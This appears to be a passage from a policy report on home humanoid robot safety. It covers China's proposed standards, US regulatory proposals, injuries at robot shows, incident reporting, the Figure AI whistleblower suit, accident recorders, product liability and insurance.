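China is moving faster, though its mandatory rules for humanoids are at a very early stage. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry asked for comments on proposals to write nine mandatory national standards, rather than on finished drafts (MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026)). The comment period lasted a week, from 3 to 9 December. RIA Novosti reports that each standard has 18 months for development, so if the projects start in January 2027, they would run until July 2028.

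The nine standards would cover electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording, whole-machine management and ethics, according to *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026). The humanoid makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard. They know what is feasible, but they also have an interest in requirements that their current robots already meet.

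The proposed ethics standard is the most relevant to homes. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* describes the following requirements:

| Subject | Proposed requirement | What the final text needs to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Each robot has a unique, tamper-proof code | Who can look up the owner behind a code |
| Private settings | Safeguards switch on automatically | Whether a bathroom door or a person undressing triggers them |
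| Stored data | Deletion within set limits, and permanent erasure when the robot is scrapped | How this fits with the separate standard on data recording |
| Intimate contact | The user explicitly confirms it in advance | Whether the "user" is the person whose body the robot touches |
| Emotional mode | One touch turns it off, and the robot may not encourage dependence | How anyone measures dependence |

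The wording on intimate contact needs the most care. A son who set up a robot for his father might count as its user, so the final text should require confirmation from the person the robot touches.

An identifier would help trace a robot after an incident, even if it has been resold. Automatic safeguards could protect guests who never saw the robot's settings, which a household's own rules often fail to do. But these safeguards would depend on the robot recognising a private situation, and many robots would need a camera for that.

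China's science ministry issued ethics guidelines for robot research and development on 30 November. They call for visible markers that identify robots as robots, and for ways to suspend a robot's work or transfer control to a person (Xinhua, *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development*, 2026). In an earlier draft plan, the industry ministry set a target for 2028 of 100 or more important standards covering humanoids (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

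China has already published six other national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) shows that at least one has the prefix GB/T, which marks a recommended standard. Companies may not make, sell or import products that violate mandatory standards, which have the prefix GB.

In Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the part on movement, explains several figures in the recommended standards. A single arm should succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp rigid objects and 85% of attempts to grasp fragile or soft ones. The robot should update its estimate of its own posture at least 200 times a second. The suggested top speed near people is 0.5 metres per second.

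The suggested speed of 0.5 metres per second, about half a strolling pace, is too high to be the only protection. The contact formula used earlier limited a 70 kg humanoid to 0.35 metres per second, and at 0.5 only a robot lighter than about 18 kg would stay within the force limit for an adult's chest. A heavy robot also needs to stop before contact. The grasping figures measure ability more than safety. A robot that fails one grasp in ten could meet the standard, but that failure rate would be dangerous when handling a pan of boiling water.

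### The case for new rules

Ingold wants the United States to sort robots into risk tiers, assess the riskier ones before sale, and put one body in charge, either an existing agency or a new "National Robotics Safety Board". Makers could get planned software changes approved in advance, as with medical devices.

| Ingold's tier | Risk | A case that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stationary AI assistants | Low | A smart speaker that sends commands to a robot with arms |
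| 2. Mobile robots without working arms | Moderate | A 4 kg vacuum and a delivery robot heavy enough to break a foot |
| 3. Mobile robots with arms | High | A light wheeled robot and a 70 kg humanoid that can fall |
| 4. Humanoids in care settings | Highest | A wheeled robot that lifts patients |

The tiers rightly separate robots with arms from vacuums. They would work better if the criteria were mass, falling energy and physical assistance instead of resemblance to a person, which does not itself cause injury. The top tier also depends on where a robot is used, which the maker may not know when it sells it. A family can buy a tier 3 humanoid and later ask it to help a grandmother out of bed. Assessors would therefore need to approve a robot for a stated scope before sale, and the robot would have to refuse work outside that scope.

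Ingold concedes that any boundaries will look arbitrary at the margins, and that assessment would add costs and could put American companies at a disadvantage. The costs could be heavy for small makers. A $2 million assessment would add $20 to the cost of each robot for a company that makes 100,000 of them, but $2,000 for a company that makes 1,000. That $2,000 is a tenth of NEO's price and two thirds of the price of PrimeBOT's cheapest model. Some promising designs might therefore never reach the market.

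He cites American drone rules as evidence that early regulation can help an industry grow. The rules gave companies workable conditions for commercial flights, such as limits on height and weight. The comparison is imperfect because no agency has the control over homes that the aviation regulator already had over airspace. Still, a robot maker might also prefer one known test to a series of lawsuits.

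### The case for waiting

Opponents of new rules argue that existing law already covers the important harms. Moe and Andrews made this argument about indoor robots in general. The CPSC can recall a dangerous robot like any other dangerous product, whatever software it runs. Voluntary standards can also change faster than laws, and the engineers who write them understand the machines. A binding rule written in 2026 might suit today's humanoids but obstruct a better design in 2029.

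China's standards illustrate that worry. E Lei says they are meant to guide the industry without restricting its technical choices, and calls the numbers a floor rather than a ceiling. One of them, a minimum of 200 posture updates a second, suits robots that constantly correct their balance. If it became compulsory, a soft, slow robot that can't fall might have to meet it for no benefit. A rule that a robot must not injure a person when it loses power would instead let the maker choose a wide base, padding or a controlled descent.

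EU machinery law mostly takes this second approach, setting safety requirements and leaving the technical details to standards. This weakens the claim that binding law must freeze designs. But requirements are hard to test without a finished standard. For example, an engineer can't work out a force limit from a requirement that a robot be "safe near children."

The claim that existing law is enough is convincing for robot vacuums, but less so for home humanoids. The standard for balancing robots excludes homes, the EU's third-party check doesn't cover the robot's planner, and the CPSC has to gather evidence of injuries before it can do much. Voluntary standards have also fallen short before. The United States had one for the stability of chests of drawers for years, but the chests kept tipping over onto children. Congress passed a law to address the problem in 2022, and a stronger version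 of the standard became mandatory in 2023.

Assessment before sale wouldn't cover every risk either. An assessor can push a standing humanoid, cut its power, press its stop button with the Wi-Fi off and measure the force of its arm. There is no comparably reliable test for whether its planner will recognise spoiled chicken in an unfamiliar fridge. A certificate based on a few hundred kitchen scenarios could give families too much confidence, and it could stop being valid as soon as the planner is replaced.

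The most defensible rule for now would require home robots to pass a short list of tests if they have arms or are heavy enough to injure someone by falling. The tests would cover falls, stopping, contact force and security, and the maker would have to repeat the relevant ones after any update that could change the results. An outside laboratory should run the tests for robots that lift or hold people. The maker should also publish what the robot's planner is permitted to do and enforce those limits with separate software, which a laboratory can test by asking the robot to do things outside them. Robot vacuums could stay under existing law.

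The United States could start without a new board. Congress could make the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) the lead agency for robots in homes and order it to adopt these tests, as Congress did with safety tests for chests of drawers. OSHA would keep its role in workplaces. The CPSC has little experience with AI planners and would need to hire people who know them.

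## Accidents: records, reporting and liability

Tests before sale can't find every fault, so makers and regulators also have to learn from accidents. Most of the public evidence on humanoid accidents in 2025 and 2026 comes from press reports about shows in China, and several of those reports followed a bystander's video.

### Injuries at robot shows

The best-documented injury happened on 12 November 2025 at a science museum in Xiangyang, in Hubei province. A kindergarten class was standing around a humanoid robot when it took two steps forward and spun with one leg raised. Its foot hit a five-year-old girl in the mouth. 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026) reports that she lost four teeth and has had five laser treatments for the scar. An employee of the company that runs the museum's exhibits was controlling the robot remotely. The museum says the operator misjudged the safe distance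 and that the robot was still in a training phase. The family says there was no barrier, no warning line and nobody watching the children.

中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) identifies the robot that kicked out four of a five-year-old girl's teeth as a Unitree, and describes injuries in two other cities, Chengdu and Urumqi. The Urumqi case appears to be the one in a video that spread worldwide, of a robot in a clown wig kicking a boy. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reports that the boy wasn't seriously hurt and that his mother complained that staff reacted slowly. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists the robot as probably a Unitree G1 and the cause as not established.

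The sources for the other two injuries are Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robot’s Dance Demo In China Turns Chaotic* (2026) and the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025).

| When and where | What happened | Injury | What controlled the robot | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025, Xiangyang museum | Spinning kick | Girl of 5 lost four teeth | A person with a remote control | 紫牛新闻 |
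| Dec 2025, test in China | Kick while copying a person's movements | Engineer in pain | Software that mimics human motion | OECD |
| Feb 2026, Chengdu shopping centre | Left its preset path and knocked someone down | Bruising to an elderly person | A preset routine; reason for leaving the path not given | 中国新闻周刊 |
| Mar 2026, Shaanxi | Arm struck a boy during a dance | Blow to the face | A dance routine; level of autonomy unclear | Asianet Newsable |
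| Jun 2026, Urumqi amusement park | Spinning kick | Boy hit in the stomach, not seriously hurt | Not established | AI Incident Database |

The causes explained so far in these reports are a person's error, a large movement near a crowd, and a missing barrier. In Shaanxi there was a cordon, but the boy was still within reach of the robot's arm. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) adds that the robot failed to detect him and carried on with its routine, though that summary is AI-generated. None of the reports describes a robot that worked out a dangerous plan from an instruction. The accidents are a good argument for distance and barriers, but they provide little evidence about the risk from a robot that decides for itself how to clear a table.

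We also can't use them to calculate how often humanoids injure people, because nobody has published the total hours of shows. Five injuries in 10,000 hours would be one every 2,000 hours, while five in a million hours would be one every 200,000. Five is also only the number that reached the press, and the Xiangyang kick attracted wide attention nine months after it happened. A rise in reports wouldn't prove that the robots were getting more dangerous either. 中国新闻周刊 cites an estimate that China's robot rental market will grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026, so total injuries could rise even if each show became safer.

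### What companies have to report

American law has three main reporting systems that could cover a robot, depending on who gets hurt and how the maker sells the machine.

| System | Who reports | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace injuries (OSHA) | Employer | An employee's death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 8 hours for a death, 24 for the rest |
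| Consumer products (CPSC) | Maker, importer, distributor or retailer | Among other things, a defect that could create a substantial hazard | 24 hours |
| Medical devices (FDA) | Maker or importer; hospitals have separate duties | A death or serious injury; makers also report malfunctions that could cause one if they happened again | Usually 30 days for makers |

The medical rules are the most useful model for near misses. Suppose a robot loses its grip while helping a man out of a chair, and he drops back unhurt. If the maker sold the robot as a medical device and learns about the slip, it probably has to report the malfunction, because a repeat could injure someone. If the maker sold the same robot as a household helper, it has to report the slip only if it concludes that the robot has a dangerous defect. The family has no duty to report the slip to anyone.

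Other events fall outside these systems because of who was involved or because nobody was hurt. If a shop's robot kicks a visitor, the shop doesn't have to tell OSHA, because the visitor isn't an employee. Carers who work directly for a family usually aren't covered either. If a pan lands beside a toddler instead of on her, a hospital has no injury to record, although the near miss may be the best warning anyone gets. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation also requires makers to report accidents caused by their products, but only those that kill someone or seriously affect their health.

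A connected robot could report its own near misses to its maker. But such records, like an employer's risk assessment, can later be used as evidence against whoever produced them, so some makers may prefer not to collect them. American aviation has partly solved this problem by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA. The aviation regulator also usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

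Ingold wants a reporting system for robots that covers near misses, privacy violations and unexpected autonomous behaviour as well as injuries, but notes that it is unclear which agency should receive the reports. The system should also collect hours of use for each kind of task. American regulators have required reports of crashes involving automated cars since 2021, but they don't require matching figures for distance driven, so the reports alone don't give a crash rate. Robot makers could easily supply the hours, because most of their robots already connect to company servers.

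### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Near misses inside a company can stay private until somebody sues. Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

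According to Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, Gruendel alleges that Figure had no proper system for reporting incidents when he joined, and that in impact tests its Figure 02 robot produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a gash about 6 mm deep in a steel refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee, and that another came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. He says the company dropped a certification of its emergency stop, and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

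Figure denies this. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports that the company says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will disprove his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says he had received a raise and a good review only weeks earlier. No judgment or settlement appears to have been reported, so Gruendel's allegations remain unproven.

Even if the refrigerator incident happened as Gruendel describes, the employer had no duty to report it to OSHA, because the robot hit a door, not a person.

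### Reconstructing an accident

Suppose Marta has a friend, Sam, round and tells her robot, "Sort out the drinks." The robot makes tea and carries it to the sofa in an open mug. Sam stretches out an arm, the robot brakes hard to avoid him, and the tea spills on his thigh. He needs hospital treatment for the burn. Two days earlier, the maker had installed an update that made the robot carry things faster.

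Marta remembers Sam knocking the robot's arm, but Sam remembers sitting still. To settle the matter, an investigator would need a recorder that stored at least this:

| Stored | What it could show about the scald |
|---|---|
| Camera images, joint positions and force readings | Whether Sam touched the arm before the mug tilted |
| The instruction, word for word, and who gave it | That Marta never mentioned tea, or asked for haste |
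| The plan, and any warnings from runtime checks | Whether the robot considered a lid or a half-full mug |
| Versions of all models, software and settings | Whether the new carrying skill was running |
| Overrides | Whether somebody had turned off a limit on hot liquids |
| Remote sessions | Whether an employee of the maker was moving the arm |

All entries must be timed by the same clock, because an error of half a second could obscure whether Sam moved before or after the robot braked. If the planner is a language model on another company's servers, the recorder must also store exactly what the robot sent and what came back. Running the model again might produce a different plan, and the company may have replaced the model since the accident.

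In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), roboticist Alan Winfield and computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued that every robot should continuously record its sensor data and the relevant parts of its internal state. They took the idea from aircraft flight recorders. They called the box ethical because nobody can hold a person or company to account for an accident without first finding out how it happened, not because the box judges whether an action is ethical. In 2022 they and two colleagues published a draft open standard for the box in social robots. One of China's nine proposed mandatory standards also covers data recording.

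Aircraft recorders are an imperfect model for recorders in home robots. After an airliner accident, independent investigators recover the recorder, and American law bars them from publishing the cockpit audio. Homes have no such investigators, and a robot's recorder could capture a family's arguments, a guest's medical complaint or a child in the bath. A spouse might also want the recording for a divorce.

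Most of this intrusion is avoidable. Two cameras that each produce 5 megabits a second fill 225 megabytes in three minutes, so the robot can easily store the last three minutes on board and continually overwrite them. It would save the video only after a collision, a hard stop or a press of a "save" button that anyone can reach. The button would cover injuries that the robot doesn't detect, such as a scald. Records of software versions, overrides and remote sessions are small and less intimate, so the robot could keep those for months. The saved video would still miss some earlier causes, such as a pan that the robot left on the hob an hour before a fire.

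Who controls the recording matters as much as its length. In Xiangyang, the girl's family repeatedly asked for the robot's running log, the operator's training records and any investigation report. Nine months later, nobody had produced them, according to 紫牛新闻. A maker that holds the only copy of a log can withhold evidence against itself, while an owner like Marta could delete the proof that she turned off a limit. The robot could keep the log encrypted at home and send only a checksum to an independent body, which would expose any later change to the log without revealing anything about the evening. A court could then order the log's release, with uninvolved people blurred out.

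### Sam's claim in the United States

The Xiangyang family is still disputing money as well as records. The operating company offered 20,000 yuan on top of medical costs, as "humanitarian assistance" rather than compensation, but the family wants 150,000. (OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) mentions a settlement, but its summary is also AI-generated, and 紫牛新闻 reported on 23 August that the two sides had not reached one.) In that case the museum has named a person who made a mistake, but nobody was steering Marta's robot, so Sam's claim will depend mainly on whether the robot was defective.

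Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and an injured person can usually rely on three theories. Mondaq's litigator thinks all three apply to home robots, though none easily.

**Design defect** means the product was unreasonably dangerous as designed. In many states, Sam would have to show that a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost. He has good evidence. The test that Tsai and colleagues cited showed that an arm can brake while barely tilting the water it carries if it takes 0.14 seconds longer to stop. The maker could also have required a lid. And if the robot's previous version carried tea more slowly and didn't spill it, the maker had already built a safer design.

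The Mondaq article questions whether anyone can identify the "design" of a neural network that rewrites itself in use. This is a problem for a robot that learns on site, but Marta's robot runs a numbered release, so its design is whatever was in that release. The update raises a different problem, because courts traditionally ask whether a product was defective when it left the maker's hands, and Marta's robot became dangerous long after that. Sam could argue that each update counts as a new delivery, or that the maker was negligent in releasing the update.

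**Manufacturing defect** applies if Marta's particular robot differed from its intended design, for instance because of a loose wrist joint. Sam wouldn't have to prove that the maker was careless. But he would have to find the fault, and Mondaq notes that the sensors, motors and AI model may come from different companies. If every robot with the update spills tea the same way, this theory doesn't help him.

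**Failure to warn** may be the easiest claim to bring, according to Mondaq. The maker may have known from its tests that the faster robot spilled more, and told owners only that it had "improved carrying". But Sam would have to show that a warning would have made a difference. Marta might have ignored it, and Sam would probably never have seen it. A lid would also protect people better than a warning in the update notes.

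### Sam's claim in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive would make several of these steps easier. Osborne Clarke explains that it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, including software sold separately from a machine. Sam could therefore claim against the company that supplied a defective planner as well as the robot's maker. He would have to prove that the product was defective and caused his injury, but not that either company was careless.

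As under machinery law, the date applies to each individual unit, so if Marta bought her robot in November 2026, the older rules would normally apply. However, under the directive's preamble, a substantial change made through a software update counts as a new placing on the market, so such an update could bring an old robot under the new law. If a defect came from an update under the maker's control, the maker can't escape liability by showing that the robot was safe when it was sold.

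Sam still has to prove the defect, but a court must presume one in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to. Sam first has to show that his claim is plausible.
- The robot broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- The robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use. Pouring tea on a guest who sat still would probably count, but spilling it after he knocked the arm might not.

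If none of these applies, the technical complexity of a neural network may still help Sam. If it makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as he shows that they are likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions, and a good recorder may be its best way to do so. An honest maker therefore has a reason to install one, and would lose much of the benefit if it hid the recordings. The family in Xiangyang would have been in a far stronger position under such a rule.

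Britain isn't bound by the directive. Osborne Clarke notes that the country's Consumer Protection Act 1987 doesn't address AI or software, though the Law Commission is reviewing the law.

### When the owner goes beyond the permitted scope

Robot makers will often blame the owner. Mondaq expects the first serious robot cases to resemble early cases over Tesla's Autopilot, with disputes over data and claims that the user misused the product. In August 2025, a Florida jury held Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash and the driver, who had been reaching for his dropped phone, 67%.

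On these facts, Marta should bear almost none of the blame. Her instruction to "sort out the drinks" was vague, but it was ordinary use, since makers sell these robots to handle vague instructions. A robot that needs more detail can ask for it.

Suppose instead that the written scope banned hot liquids near guests, and Marta turned the ban off with her PIN after reading a clear warning. She would then bear a substantial share of the blame. If the robot had dropped the ban because anyone in the room said "yes, go on", most of the blame would return to the maker for designing a safeguard that a guest could remove. If nobody had changed the scope and the robot had carried the tea anyway, Marta would have done nothing wrong. So the scope and the record of overrides are useful evidence for a careful owner as well as for the maker.

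The split affects Sam differently depending on where he lives. Say his losses come to $200,000 and the court blames Marta for 30%. In some American states, he would have to collect $140,000 from the maker and $60,000 from Marta, and would go without the $60,000 if she couldn't pay. Under the EU directive, the maker of a defective robot owes him the full amount even if Marta contributed, and may then try to recover part of it from her under national law. Only Sam's own fault, such as grabbing the arm for fun, could reduce his claim. The EU rule seems fairer to guests, who had no say in how the owner set up the robot.

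### Should compliance protect the maker?

Ingold proposes that makers who comply with an established safety framework should be liable only for negligence, while others face strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. This would give companies a strong reason to test their robots properly. A small maker could also estimate its legal risk before selling anything, which is hard to do now.

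Ingold acknowledges that the proposal needs a definition of compliance for each class of robot, and no mature framework exists for home humanoids. Even with such a framework, the proposal would move some of the cost of accidents to people like Sam. If the robot passed every required test but none involved a full mug and a sudden stop, the maker may not have been negligent, and Sam would have to cover the costs of his own burn. Tests are least complete for the planner's decisions, so this could happen often with general-purpose robots.

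The reward would also depend on the type of defect. Design-defect claims in many American states already depend on whether the maker's choices were reasonable, which is close to negligence. The proposal would have more effect on manufacturing defects. A maker with excellent paperwork could avoid paying for harm caused by a loose wrist joint, for which it is strictly liable today. In the EU, the proposal would conflict with the directive, which doesn't let member states set a weaker standard.

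A better reward would be to protect compliant makers from punitive damages, which American juries can add to punish especially bad conduct, while leaving them liable for the injury itself. The maker, unlike Sam, can spread the cost of a burn over thousands of sales. If a maker didn't comply or couldn't produce a log, courts would presume that its robot was defective.

### Insurance

Sam may get some money without suing anyone. Many American homeowner's policies cover a few thousand dollars of a guest's medical bills, no matter who was at fault, and liability coverage may pay more if Marta was negligent. If she rents her flat and has no insurance, he has to seek money from the robot's maker.

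The maker's own insurance cover may be uncertain. Mondaq warns that product liability policies probably weren't written for a machine that changes its behaviour after sale, and that most cyber policies exclude bodily injury. If an attacker took over the robot and threw the tea, each insurer could say the other should pay. Insurers call this "silent AI" cover because the policy doesn't explicitly include or exclude the risk.

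Even with clearer wording, an insurer needs to know how often robots injure people before it can set a premium. Suppose a robot works 1,000 hours a year and an average claim is $200,000. If it injures someone once every 100,000 hours, expected claims are $2,000 a year, the price of four months of a NEO. At one injury every 10 million hours, they are $20 a year. Without reports of injuries and hours, an insurer can't tell which figure is closer, so it will either charge too much or exclude robots. Insurers could also offer lower premiums to owners whose robots have a recorder and a fixed scope. This could give households some of the protections that regulators don't yet require, but a family that couldn't afford the premium would have the same robot without insurance.
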